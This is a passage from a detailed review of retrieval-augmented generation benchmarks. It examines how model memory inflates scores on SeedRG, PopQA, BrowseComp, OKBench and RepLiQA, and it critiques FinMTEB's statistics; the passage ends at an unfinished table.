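There is also evidence against the assumption that a model will still correctly answer the questions it knows after it is given retrieved documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. GPT-3 answered 34% of them correctly without documents. With the top passage from a dense retriever, it answered another 17% of the questions correctly but got 10% wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The formula would give 34 + 17 = 51%, but GPT-3 scored 41%. Bad retrieval probably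 caused most of the losses, since only 14% of the passages in those cases contained the answer.

If retrieval spoils a share s of the known answers, accuracy is

A = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)r.

For GPT-3 on PopQA, s was 10/34, or about 29%. Retrievers can differ in s as well as in r, so a test full of familiar facts can show which retrievers mislead the model. Misleading retrieval may explain why GraphRAG had the lowest score with every model on the original WikiHop questions, but only question-by-question results could confirm this.

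### Are the rewritten questions a better test?

SeedRG reduces what models can answer from memory. Liu and colleagues report a reduction of at least 78%, but their table shows smaller reductions in two of nine cases, both for Claude, whose accuracy without context fell by 71% on HotpotQA and by 67% on WikiHop (from 38.6% to 12.9%). The largest reduction was 97%, for GPT-5 on HotpotQA. The models still scored 14% to 17% on the rewritten QASC questions, but guessing among QASC's eight choices would give 12.5%.

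The comparison of retrieval systems is much less certain because the sets contain only 74, 70 and 100 questions. On the rewritten HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 answered 35 correctly with HippoRAG and 22 with OG-RAG. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 33 percentage points. GPT-5 answered only two more questions correctly with HippoRAG than with ordinary embedding search. Liu and colleagues also generated the WikiHop set four times and found that the best and worst systems stayed the same with GPT-5. This suggests that the choice of new names matters little, but regenerating the set does not make up for having so few original questions.

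HippoRAG beat GraphRAG and OG-RAG on the original HotpotQA and WikiHop questions with all three models, although Liu and colleagues claim that the original benchmarks do not show this ranking. The near-tie between systems that they describe on the original HotpotQA questions occurred only with GPT-5. On the rewritten HotpotQA questions, Claude scored the same with HippoRAG and GraphRAG, although they claim that HippoRAG consistently beats both other systems on the rewritten questions.

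A bigger problem is that the rewritten questions are harder even when the model is given the right passages. GPT-5's gold-context accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 84% to 43%, and accuracy also fell for every other combination of model and question set. The structure check was supposed to keep the difficulty constant, and the graphs changed very little. Liu and colleagues found that rearranging the links in the graphs lowers accuracy, which suggests that structure affects difficulty but doesn't show that two questions with the same structure are equally hard.

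Part of the fall may come from losing the help of memory. A model that knows the answer can get a question right even if the passages are unclear or incomplete. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found no such fall in a larger experiment. They built two matching collections of documents from Wikidata, one with real names and one with invented names, and wrote 1,200 questions for each. GPT-5-mini had these scores:

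| What GPT-5-mini received | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| No documents (F1) | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| Gold documents and distractors (F1) | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Results of one search (F1) | 49.8 | 24.4 |
| Recall at 5 for that search | 56.1 | 45.0 |

The other three models in the results table also read the documents better with invented names than with real ones. Unfamiliar names therefore don't necessarily make a text harder to understand, and any added difficulty may come from how SeedRG rewrites the text. Gu and colleagues generated new documents for the invented world and then put the real names in. SeedRG puts new names into existing text, where it can miss a nickname or leave a detail that no longer fits.

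Faulty passages can't explain all of GPT-5's errors, though. Given the same gold passages, Claude correctly answered 54 of the 74 rewritten HotpotQA questions and GPT-5 only 32, so Claude got at least 22 right that GPT-5 got wrong. GPT-5 may decline to answer more often when the names are unfamiliar, or the scoring may have marked some of its correct answers wrong because of their wording. GPT-5 also answered three more questions correctly with HippoRAG, and one more with embedding search, than with the gold passages, but these differences may be due to chance.

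In the *SynthWorlds* experiment, the retriever used GPT-5-mini to build its index and found fewer of the relevant documents when the names were invented, so the search component may benefit from memory too. If so, a test with invented names is a better guide to performance on private documents, but its scores can't be used to calculate how much the generator's memory contributed to scores on the original versions.

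### Benchmark ageing

Liu and colleagues argue that leakage gets worse with time, a process they call benchmark ageing. Training data collected after a benchmark appears include its questions or the facts behind them, so no-context accuracy rises. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect, since they tested three models from about the same period, but Gu and colleagues give an example. MuSiQue, a multi-hop question set from 2021, was designed to include only questions that models could not answer without the text. Llama 3.3 70B later reached an F1 score of more than 26% without the text.

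Benchmarks can also become outdated as the world changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examines old question sets whose reference answers are no longer true. Supplying the original passages can make the problem worse, because a model may follow the outdated text instead of giving the current answer, and then be scored as correct because its answer matches the key.

SeedRG can remedy leakage because anyone can generate another version with new names once models have learned the old one. Its invented facts also do not go out of date. Users would still have to say which version they tested, and scores from different versions would be comparable only if the versions were similarly difficult.

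### Does Wikipedia have to go?

The SeedRG results support part of the case against Wikipedia. Models can answer many of the usual questions from memory, which can make retrieval systems look more alike than they are. But the results weaken the conclusion that evaluators need a different source, because rewriting removes most of the help from memory while keeping the multi-hop questions and their supporting passages. The rewritten articles are still in encyclopedia language, so they cannot show how a system handles the specialised language of contracts or medical notes.

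Asking about obscure facts may also limit how much memory helps. *When Not to Trust Language Models* measured the popularity of each subject in PopQA by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, barely more than the 15% for a much smaller model. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Retrieval helped most with unpopular ones, where a small model with a retriever beat GPT-3 without one. Natural Questions is mostly about popular subjects, so its no-context scores overstate how well those models recall Wikipedia as a whole.

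Newer models have stored far more of Wikipedia's obscure facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages and gave models the text just before each fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro supplied 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth.

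Recalling the facts in response to ordinary questions was harder. A fact counted as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. Without reasoning before it answered, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Reasoning first raised these shares by 20.1 and 11.3 percentage points, respectively. Testing a model without reasoning may therefore badly underestimate how much of a benchmark of obscure Wikipedia facts it can answer from memory.

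This finding also affects how to interpret no-context accuracy. A retriever may return a passage from the right article that does not contain the answer, but the passage could still resemble the model's training text closely enough for the model to recall the answer. The model would then fail without documents and succeed with retrieval, so it would appear to have found the answer in the passage.

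Models leave out most of the facts they have learned when given an open-ended prompt about a subject. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted 20 models for facts about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects and compared the responses with Wikipedia and other web pages. No model's responses included more than 35% of the facts in the reference material. GPT-5.4's included 26%, and the sources supported 67% of its statements. These low coverage figures are consistent with those of Calderon and colleagues, because a model may leave out a fact that it could supply in answer to a direct question. They suggest that an evaluator has to ask a model the exact question, rather than ask for facts about the subject, to find out whether the model can answer it from memory.

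### Search agents that check what they already know

Tests of agents that search the web over many steps have the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require persistent browsing. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. Counting the best of several attempts somewhat overstates how well a model can answer from memory. This also applies to *LiveSearchBench* (2025), where models that made several attempts without searching caught up with models that searched and answered once.

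The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection from which they had removed every document that supported the answer. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions without searching and 6.2% when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. When agents searched the full collection, more than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a document. When a search found supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

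*LiveBrowseComp* presents this as evidence that agents guess an answer and use the web to confirm it. The queries fit that explanation, but guessing and checking is also a reasonable way to search. The drop in accuracy after the evidence was removed could even mean that the agents trusted documents too much, since they gave up correct answers after reading misleading documents. Either way, the experiment is a much stronger example than PopQA of retrieval leading agents to give up answers they knew.

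The researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on records of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. Checkers rejected a question if they found older pages with the same information, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without searching, no model answered more than 2% correctly. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research.

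Removing memory narrowed the differences here. The best and worst models were 26 points apart on BrowseComp and 15 points apart on the new questions. This may look like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues expected, but they compared retrievers with the same model, so m was constant. When the models differ, m differs too. Two models that know shares m₁ and m₂ and search equally well will score

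A₁ − A₂ = (m₁ − m₂)(1 − r)

apart, purely because one knows more. Familiar questions can therefore hide differences between retrievers and create differences between models. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions, which would make sense if it searched well but knew less than the others.

### Questions from the day's news

The new BrowseComp-style questions took a lot of human work. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates question writing. Its program collects news articles from the previous 24 hours, then GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each and removes unclear ones. The set for 22 March 2025 contained 2,350 questions and cost about $4.21 to generate and check. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of questions to be clear and found every answer correct in a smaller sample.

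Using recent news did not reliably stop models from answering from memory. The largest Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored 54% to 57% without any documents, while guessing among the four choices would give 25%. Li and colleagues explain that many articles continue stories that models have already read about. Some questions are about old facts, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on article dates, as RGB did, and should measure accuracy without documents. *LiveBrowseComp* avoided the problem by excluding well-known events, checking for older sources and offering no answer choices.

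The articles still made a large difference. With the correct article, most models above about four billion parameters scored 90% to 95%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.5% with BM25's top three articles from the day's news, and 77.7% with those from DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the many distinctive names in news reports, which suit a keyword search, and to the dense retriever's training on other kinds of text. They also prompted GPT-4.1 to copy each answer word for word from the article, so shared wording may have favoured BM25, as it may have on DomainRAG.

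## RepLiQA: invented documents compared with Wikipedia trivia

RepLiQA is a set of questions about imaginary people, places and events, each with a document that was new to language models when the set appeared. Paid writers wrote the documents from scratch, whereas SeedRG puts new names into old text. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models on these questions and documents, and on TriviaQA, which supplies the Wikipedia comparison that DomainRAG lacked. They concluded that models depend heavily on memory and that larger models are not reliably better at reading. Those models are now out of date, but researchers have since used the same questions to test newer ones.

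### Invented articles in ordinary English

Most of the RepLiQA researchers work at ServiceNow, a business software company. ServiceNow (2024) presented the dataset as a way for organisations to choose a model to use with their own policies, logs and other records.

The company hired a data firm, whose 80 to 90 writers in India produced articles of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, including local news, cybersecurity, company policies and folklore. The writers used random name generators and checked that the names did not belong to real people or organisations. One article reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University.

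Other workers wrote five questions about each document after seeing only an automatic summary of it. A third group looked for each answer in the full text and marked the question as unanswerable if they could not find it. The dataset has 17,954 documents and 89,770 questions, and about a fifth of the questions are unanswerable.

The documents contain some real information. One question is what a banshee is an omen of in folklore, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "death" without the document. There are also signs that a chatbot wrote some of the text, although the data firm said that its writers used no language models. Monteiro and colleagues found 25 documents that end with a note such as "No conclusion provided as requested", and about 130 with unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]". An automatic detector gave inconclusive results.

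Specialised collections are expected to contain both facts that models do not already know and specialised language. RepLiQA's facts are mostly unfamiliar, but its documents are written in the language of ordinary articles. It also does not test retrieval, because models are given the document each question is about.

### Results with and without the documents

Monteiro and colleagues used the first fifth of RepLiQA and the part of TriviaQA whose documents come from Wikipedia. Their main score was answer recall, the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the response. This differs from recall at k, which measures a retriever.

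Of the 18 models, 16 have published scores on both RepLiQA and the Wikipedia trivia set, and all 16 did worse on RepLiQA, by an average of 24 points. Cohere's Command R+ fell from 86.5 to 46.4, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fell by only nine points. With thousands of questions in each set, the standard errors are at most half a point, so chance cannot explain these drops.

The researchers also gave six of the models the questions alone. These are the answer recall scores:

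| Model | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 86.8 | 8.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral Large | 88.1 | 86.8 | 26.5 | 72.3 |
| Mistral Small | 80.9 | 84.3 | 23.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.4 | 87.0 | 16.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 71.0 | 19.4 | 54.8 |

The RepLiQA scores without documents cover only the answerable questions, while the scores with documents appear to cover all questions, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

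On TriviaQA, only Llama 3 8B scored much lower without the documents. GPT-4o scored six points higher without them, which Monteiro and colleagues attribute to distracting text in the documents. The prompt may also have contributed, because when models had a document, it included an instruction to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the document did not contain the answer. TriviaQA's documents were collected separately from its questions, so some may lack the answer, and a model that followed the instruction could lose credit on a question it would have answered correctly without the document.

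These TriviaQA results are better evidence about memory than the drop in scores between the two sets, because the questions are the same with and without documents. They show that TriviaQA could hardly measure what a document adds for these models. They do not support the researchers' broader claim that models rely more on memory than on the documents they receive, since a correct answer could have come from either. On RepLiQA, where memory was little help, GPT-4o's score rose from 9 to 61 when it had the document.

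*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by contrast, uses web documents that models may have seen in training, but pairs them with new requests and tells models to use only the document. It argues that this is reasonable because people often ask for help with well-known texts. Its score measures whether the document supports the response, so a model loses credit for adding outside facts, even true ones. However, a model could still get credit for remembering a fact that is also in the document.

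### Other reasons for the lower scores

RepLiQA's reference answers are often full sentences, which makes answer recall a harsh measure. In one reference answer, a Dr. Moreno links too little sleep to a higher risk of "mental health disorders such as depression and anxiety". The response "increased risk of depression and anxiety" would be reasonable but would score only 26%, because it contains five of the reference answer's 19 words, ignoring articles.

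The prompt's instruction was to keep answers "as short, direct, and concise as possible", so a model that followed it closely would tend to score worse. This may explain part of the large drop for Command R+, which had the lowest recall of the 18 models on RepLiQA but the fourth-highest precision (the share of the response's words that appear in the reference).

Recall can understate accuracy. In a later experiment, Cherubin and Paverd (2025, *Highlight & Summarize*) gave GPT-4.1 mini documents from a newer RepLiQA release. A language-model grader judged about 94% of its answers correct, but its answer recall was only 78%.

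RepLiQA's unanswerable questions may also lower its scores, since TriviaQA has no such category. If a model got every unanswerable question wrong, its overall score would be 79% of its score on the answerable ones. Dividing each published score by 0.79 therefore gives the highest score the model could have had on answerable questions. For Mistral Large this maximum is 91.6, which is above its TriviaQA score, so the unanswerable questions could account for its whole drop. The same is true for Claude 3 Sonnet and Snowflake Arctic. For the other 13 models, some of the drop would remain. Command R+ would still drop by at least 28 points.

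Document length, by contrast, probably makes answers harder to find in TriviaQA's documents, since many Wikipedia articles are much longer than 1,000 words. Trivia questions usually have a short, well-defined answer, while RepLiQA also asks what somebody noted or recommended.

In the more controlled *SynthWorlds* comparison, four models read documents with invented names slightly better than documents with real ones. These models were newer than most of those tested on RepLiQA, but the result suggests that unfamiliar facts alone do not make a document much harder to read. Much of RepLiQA's drop may come from its scoring and questions.

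### The finding on model size

Monteiro and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same companies, guessing the size order of several closed models from their names and prices. Larger models generally did better on TriviaQA but had no consistent advantage on RepLiQA, where they report that GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 (the version tested was GPT-4o), Claude 3 Haiku beat Sonnet, and Command R beat Command R+. They suggest that size improves memory more reliably than reading.

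The full results give a different impression. In each cell, the smaller model's score comes first:

| Smaller and larger model | TriviaQA recall | RepLiQA recall | RepLiQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 81.0, 86.8 | 59.0, 60.9 | 33.3, 61.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 89.0, 75.4 | 65.8, 66.5 | 46.9, 55.4 |
| Command R, Command R+ | 85.8, 86.5 | 50.2, 46.4 | 47.2, 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 71.0, 87.0 | 54.8, 56.4 | 50.5, 55.3 |
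| Mixtral 8x7B, 8x22B | 88.7, 90.6 | 63.7, 65.4 | 42.1, 46.3 |

Only one of the three reported reversals, Command R's lead over Command R+, appears in these recall scores. The other two probably come from a separate chart that leaves out the unanswerable questions. If so, GPT-4o and Sonnet must have been better than their smaller counterparts at recognising when a document had no answer. An organisation choosing a model would want to consider that ability.

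GPT-3.5's recall also benefits from long answers, which are more likely to include the reference words. Its recall was 34.7 without any document, although almost none of its responses matched the reference exactly. F1 also penalises unnecessary words, and the larger model has the higher F1 in all five pairs. Among the three Mistral models, however, Mistral Small has a higher F1 than Mistral Large.

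Llama 3 70B led the 8B model by 16 points on TriviaQA when both were given documents and by 25 points when they weren't, but by less than two points on RepLiQA. Its advantage on TriviaQA evidently came largely from facts it had learned in training. A buyer who relied on TriviaQA could pay for a much larger model and get little improvement on private documents.

### Results for newer models

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested 18 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the last part of RepLiQA. They used only questions whose answers appear word for word in the document, which makes the scoring fairer. For each question, the model received 20 paragraphs, one of which contained the answer, and a response counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.7.

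They also used NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news articles. These require a model to combine two articles, for example to work out the time between two events. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | RepLiQA | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.5 | 84.8 |
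| GPT-5 mini | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8 | 96.1 |

On RepLiQA, scores rise with model size up to about eight billion parameters and change little after that. An 8B Llama model scores 78.2%, and a newer 70B one scores 79.4%. On NeoQA, scores keep rising with size in the Qwen3 family, and GPT-5.2 beats Qwen3 8B by almost 19 points. The gap between OpenAI's open-weight models is even larger, with 57.2% for the 20B version and 86.0% for the 120B one. Llama's 70B model, however, scored slightly below its 8B model.

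The size finding therefore still holds for looking up a single stated fact, but not for most models when they have to combine facts. The RepLiQA questions may now be too easy to distinguish between models that are good at reading documents. Some of the remaining errors are probably differences in wording, since even GPT-4.1 mini got about 94% right according to Cherubin and Paverd's grader.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that the task matters. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that larger models did better on every task, especially those that required reasoning or combining information from several sources.

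The contrast between invented and Wikipedia documents also holds for GPT-5.2. On RepLiQA, providing the documents raised the model's F1 from 16.0 to 88.2, a gain of 72 points. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop set based on Wikipedia, it raised F1 from 36.0 to 75.8, a gain of 40 points. MuSiQue is harder even with the documents, so the model's memory accounts for only part of the difference between the two gains.

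Models can sometimes score well above chance on questions about invented facts without seeing the source documents. GPT-5.2 answered 46.7% of the NeoQA questions correctly without the articles, while random guessing among six choices would give 17%. It may have ruled out implausible choices, which a model can't do on RepLiQA because its questions have no answer choices.

### Questions without answers

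RepLiQA's unanswerable questions test whether a model declines to answer when a document lacks the answer. Monteiro and colleagues found that all the models they tested on these questions declined more often with a document than without one. When given only the question, the models tended to make up an answer. But in Cherubin and Paverd's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions.

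However, RepLiQA's questions contain clues to whether they can be answered. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained simple classifiers to predict which questions have answers. Using only the question, one classifier could rank a random answerable question against a random unanswerable one correctly 98% of the time. Another used only the number of words in the question and the document, and averaged 95% accuracy across the two kinds of question, where guessing would give 50%. Similar classifiers scored 51% to 54% on SQuAD 2.0, a Wikipedia-based set that also includes unanswerable questions.

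A system trained on RepLiQA could therefore learn to decline to answer at the right times without reading the documents. GPT-4.1 mini's low score suggests that a model without such training does not automatically pick up the clues.

### Staged release

ServiceNow tried to keep RepLiQA out of training data for longer by dividing it into five parts of almost equal size and publishing them between June 2024 and June 2025. It assigned documents to the parts at random within each topic, so a model that had seen none of them should score about the same on each. Monteiro and colleagues recommended using the newest part and reporting a "leakage gap":

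leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the newest part.

If a model scored 80 on the first part and 74 on the newest, the six-point gap would suggest that it had learned some of the first part in training. The first part was exposed even before publication, because the researchers sent its questions to outside companies' models in May 2024.

This protection ended with the last release on 9 June 2025. A model developed since then could have been trained on all five parts, and its leakage gap would then be close to zero, just as if it had been trained on none. Evaluators can still measure accuracy without documents. GPT-5.2 came out after the last release, and its F1 without documents is 16.0, close to the 10 to 16 that the six models of 2024 scored on the first part. The comparison is rough because Buchmann and Gurevych selected their questions differently, but it gives no sign that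 GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers. The model could still have stored facts that it produces only when given the surrounding text, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia.

Replacing the set in the same way would be expensive. The data firm's workers received a total of 620 rupees per document, or about 11 million rupees (roughly $130,000) for the whole collection, not including the firm's charges.

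## FinMTEB: whether search models ranked on general text keep their rank on financial text

FinMTEB is a collection of tests for embedding models, the neural networks that dense retrievers use to turn text into lists of numbers. Tang and Yang (2024) introduced it in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* as a financial counterpart to MTEB, the usual collection of general tests. They tested seven models on both and concluded that performance on general text does not correlate with performance on financial text.

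Embedding models do not write answers, so they cannot answer from memory instead of using the documents. FinMTEB therefore mainly tests how a field's language and structure affect performance, rather than how unfamiliar facts do.

For someone choosing an embedding model, how the models rank matters more than their scores. If every model scored ten points lower on financial text, the top model on the general leaderboard would still be the best one, so a financial benchmark helps only if it ranks the models differently.

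### What MTEB and FinMTEB contain

An embedding model has to represent each passage before knowing what anyone will ask about it. Financial text may make this harder. *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) gives the example of "liability", a neutral legal term in general use that has negative connotations in finance. It also points to the standard risk warnings in company reports, which take up space and carry little information.

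The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) dates from 2022 and is still the reference leaderboard for text embedding models, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026). Its current English version has 41 datasets (*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, 2026). MTEB covers much more than Wikipedia. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which alters existing test texts to make them harder, includes banking queries, biomedical preprints and newsgroup posts. Tang and Yang therefore compare financial text with general text, not with Wikipedia alone.

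FinMTEB has 64 datasets, 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, and uses the same seven types of task as MTEB:

| Task type | What the embeddings are for | Example of financial text | English datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finding passages relevant to a query | Questions about company reports | 10 |
| Classification | Sorting texts into known categories | Central bank statements on interest rates | 8 |
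| Clustering | Grouping similar texts | Consumer complaints | 6 |
| Reranking | Reordering a short list of results | Questions with candidate answers | 3 |
| Pair classification | Deciding whether two texts match | News headlines | 3 |
| Summarisation | Comparing a text with its summary | Transcripts of earnings calls | 3 |
| Semantic similarity | Judging how close two sentences are in meaning | Sentences from annual reports | 2 |

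Only the retrieval and reranking tasks resemble what a RAG system does. FinMTEB and MTEB also overlap. FinMTEB uses FiQA, a set of financial questions that is also part of the search benchmark BEIR. Elastic, a search software company, treats BEIR as equivalent to MTEB's retrieval section. One of FinMTEB's clustering sets consists of company descriptions from Wikipedia.

### Seven models on both benchmarks

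All seven models scored lower on FinMTEB, by an average of 4.4 points:

| Model | MTEB score | FinMTEB score | MTEB rank | FinMTEB rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 1 | 2 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | 2 | 4 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | 3 | 1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | 4 | 5 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 5 | 3 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 6 | 6 |
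| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 7 | 7 |

The leader on general text, bge-en-icl, lost 8.58 points on financial text and fell behind e5-mistral overall. But bge-en-icl was still slightly ahead on retrieval, by 67.9 to 67.5, in the 2025 study's scores for each task. The overall lead of e5-mistral comes almost entirely from semantic similarity and pair classification, so the change of leader makes practically no difference for a RAG system.

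The size of the overall drop is also hard to interpret. FinMTEB's overall score gives each task type equal weight, so the two English similarity datasets count as much as the ten retrieval datasets. Most models in the 2025 study scored above 96 on reranking and below 45 on similarity. A different mix of tasks could make the drop larger or smaller without any change in the models.

### Controlling for difficult text

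FinMTEB's sentences are longer than MTEB's, with an average of 26.4 tokens against 18.2. Tang and Yang therefore wanted to know whether the models had trouble with finance or just with difficult text. They measured the difficulty of each dataset in four ways:

- **ChatGPT's error rate** is the share of a dataset's items that GPT-4o mini got wrong when the researchers turned them into questions.
- **The Gunning Fog Index** estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. It is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).
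- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the words are. If p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w, entropy is −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).
- **Dependency distance** is the average number of positions between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject.

They first sorted the datasets into low, medium and high difficulty on each measure. The models did worse on the financial datasets in every group. They then fitted a straight line for each benchmark, performance = intercept + β × difficulty. The intercept is the predicted performance when difficulty is zero:

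| Measure of difficulty | MTEB intercept | FinMTEB intercept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's error rate | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Gunning Fog Index | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Dependency distance | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

A gap remains on all four measures, but its size is uncertain. Tang and Yang write that they rescaled performance and difficulty to run from 0 to 1, yet one intercept is 1.23, which is outside that range. They may have left the dependency distances unscaled. If so, the intercept is the prediction for a distance of zero between linked words, which no sentence can have. At MTEB's average distance of 2.49, the two lines predict 0.56 and 0.49, a gap of about 0.08 instead of 0.30.

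Three of the measures describe only the text, not other things that make a test hard, such as the number of passages to search, the number of categories or mistakes in the answer key. ChatGPT's error rate comes closest to measuring the difficulty of the task itself. With that measure, the gap at zero difficulty is smallest, but it widens as the error rate rises. Controlling for this error rate could also hide part of a real effect, because the difficulty of financial language may cause both GPT-4o mini's mistakes and those of the embedding models.

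### Model and domain in the retrieval tests

Tang and Yang also used an analysis of variance to calculate how much of the variation in scores was associated with the model, how much with the domain (general or financial), and how much was left over. For each task, they drew 500 samples of 50 examples for every combination of model and benchmark, which gave 7,000 scores. The effect size for each factor is its variation divided by the sum of that variation and the leftover variation.

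For retrieval, the effect size was 104.25/(104.25 + 13.42) = 0.89 for the model and 6.16/(6.16 + 13.42) = 0.31 for the domain. The models' average scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, while the two benchmarks differed by about 6 points, though the analysis does not show which benchmark had the higher retrieval scores. The model also mattered more than the domain in reranking, but the domain mattered much more in classification and clustering.

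Tang and Yang conclude that the model has little influence on the average across all tasks, with an effect size of 0.00. The 0.00 is probably a rounding error, since their reported test statistic (F = 1.34, with 6 and 6 degrees of freedom) corresponds to an effect size of 0.57.

None of these effect sizes directly shows whether models keep their rank. That depends on how much the gaps between models change from one benchmark to the other, which statisticians call the interaction. Tang and Yang did not separate it from the remainder, but their figures still set a limit. Even if the whole remainder for retrieval were interaction, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the models' average scores on the two benchmarks would be at least

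(104.25 − 13.42)/(104.25 + 13.42) = 0.77.

One or two very weak models could produce a correlation this high even if the leaders swapped ranks. Still, the general retrieval scores were evidently quite informative about the financial ones. For the average across all tasks, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.15, so the order may change more on tasks other than retrieval.

### Are the two rankings unrelated?

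Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

For the seven overall scores, the squared differences in rank are 1, 4, 4, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which sum to 14. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 84/336 = 0.75. This is fairly strong agreement and is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rankings are uncorrelated.

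Seven models are too few to establish whether the two rankings are related, though. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.96, which is consistent with anything from no relationship to an almost perfect one.

Tang and Yang's correlations for each task range from −0.80 for classification to 0.60 for summarisation, with 0.30 for retrieval, and none is statistically significant. Tang and Yang take this as evidence that the rankings are unrelated, but non-significant results from so few models are weak evidence of that.

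The published correlations also seem to come from five models, not seven. All the published values are multiples of 0.1, as ρ must be with five models and no ties. Seven models cannproduce 0.30 or −0.80, and the published p-values also fit five models. With so few models, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. Some of the negative correlations may also depend on small differences in score. In the 2025 study, five of the original models scored within four points of one another on financial classification.

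That study tested 15 models and called general benchmarks "a poor predictor" of success on financial tasks. It supported this claim with another analysis of variance, which has the same limits. It also revised two of the earlier scores, raising bge-large from 58.95 to 63.01 and instructor-base from 54.79 to 58.86. With these changes, the correlation is 0.71 for the original seven models and 0.90 for the five that appear in both studies' results tables.

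*MTEB-BR* (2026) compared the ranks of 55 models on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard and on a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese. The correlation was again 0.75, but with so many models the 95% interval was much narrower, from 0.54 to 0.89. The rankings differed most on retrieval, partly because the Brazilian benchmark deliberately leaves out translated search questions of the kind the multilingual leaderboard uses. The benchmark covers a language rather than a specialised field, so the result only suggests what a larger financial study might find. A correlation of this size would make a general leaderboard useful for drawing up a shortlist but unreliable for picking the best model.

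In the 2025 study, training on financial text helped one model but was evidently no substitute for a good general search model. Tang and Yang adapted e5-mistral to finance, which raised its retrieval score from 67.5 to 71.1. Voyage's commercial model, voyage-3-large, scored 74.6. FinBERT, an older model trained on financial text, scored 11.0, below the 20.8 of a simple method that counts words.

### DRAGONBench: retrievers in four specialised fields

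Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, built a benchmark called DRAGONBench from eight collections in four fields: video games, medicine, university admissions and software documentation. People who knew the subjects wrote the questions. The researchers chose six small retrievers from the MTEB leaderboard and tested them on the four largest collections, with these scores for the top three results on single-document questions:

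| Retriever | Hearthstone (game) | Zelda (game) | Drugs.com | Mayo Clinic |
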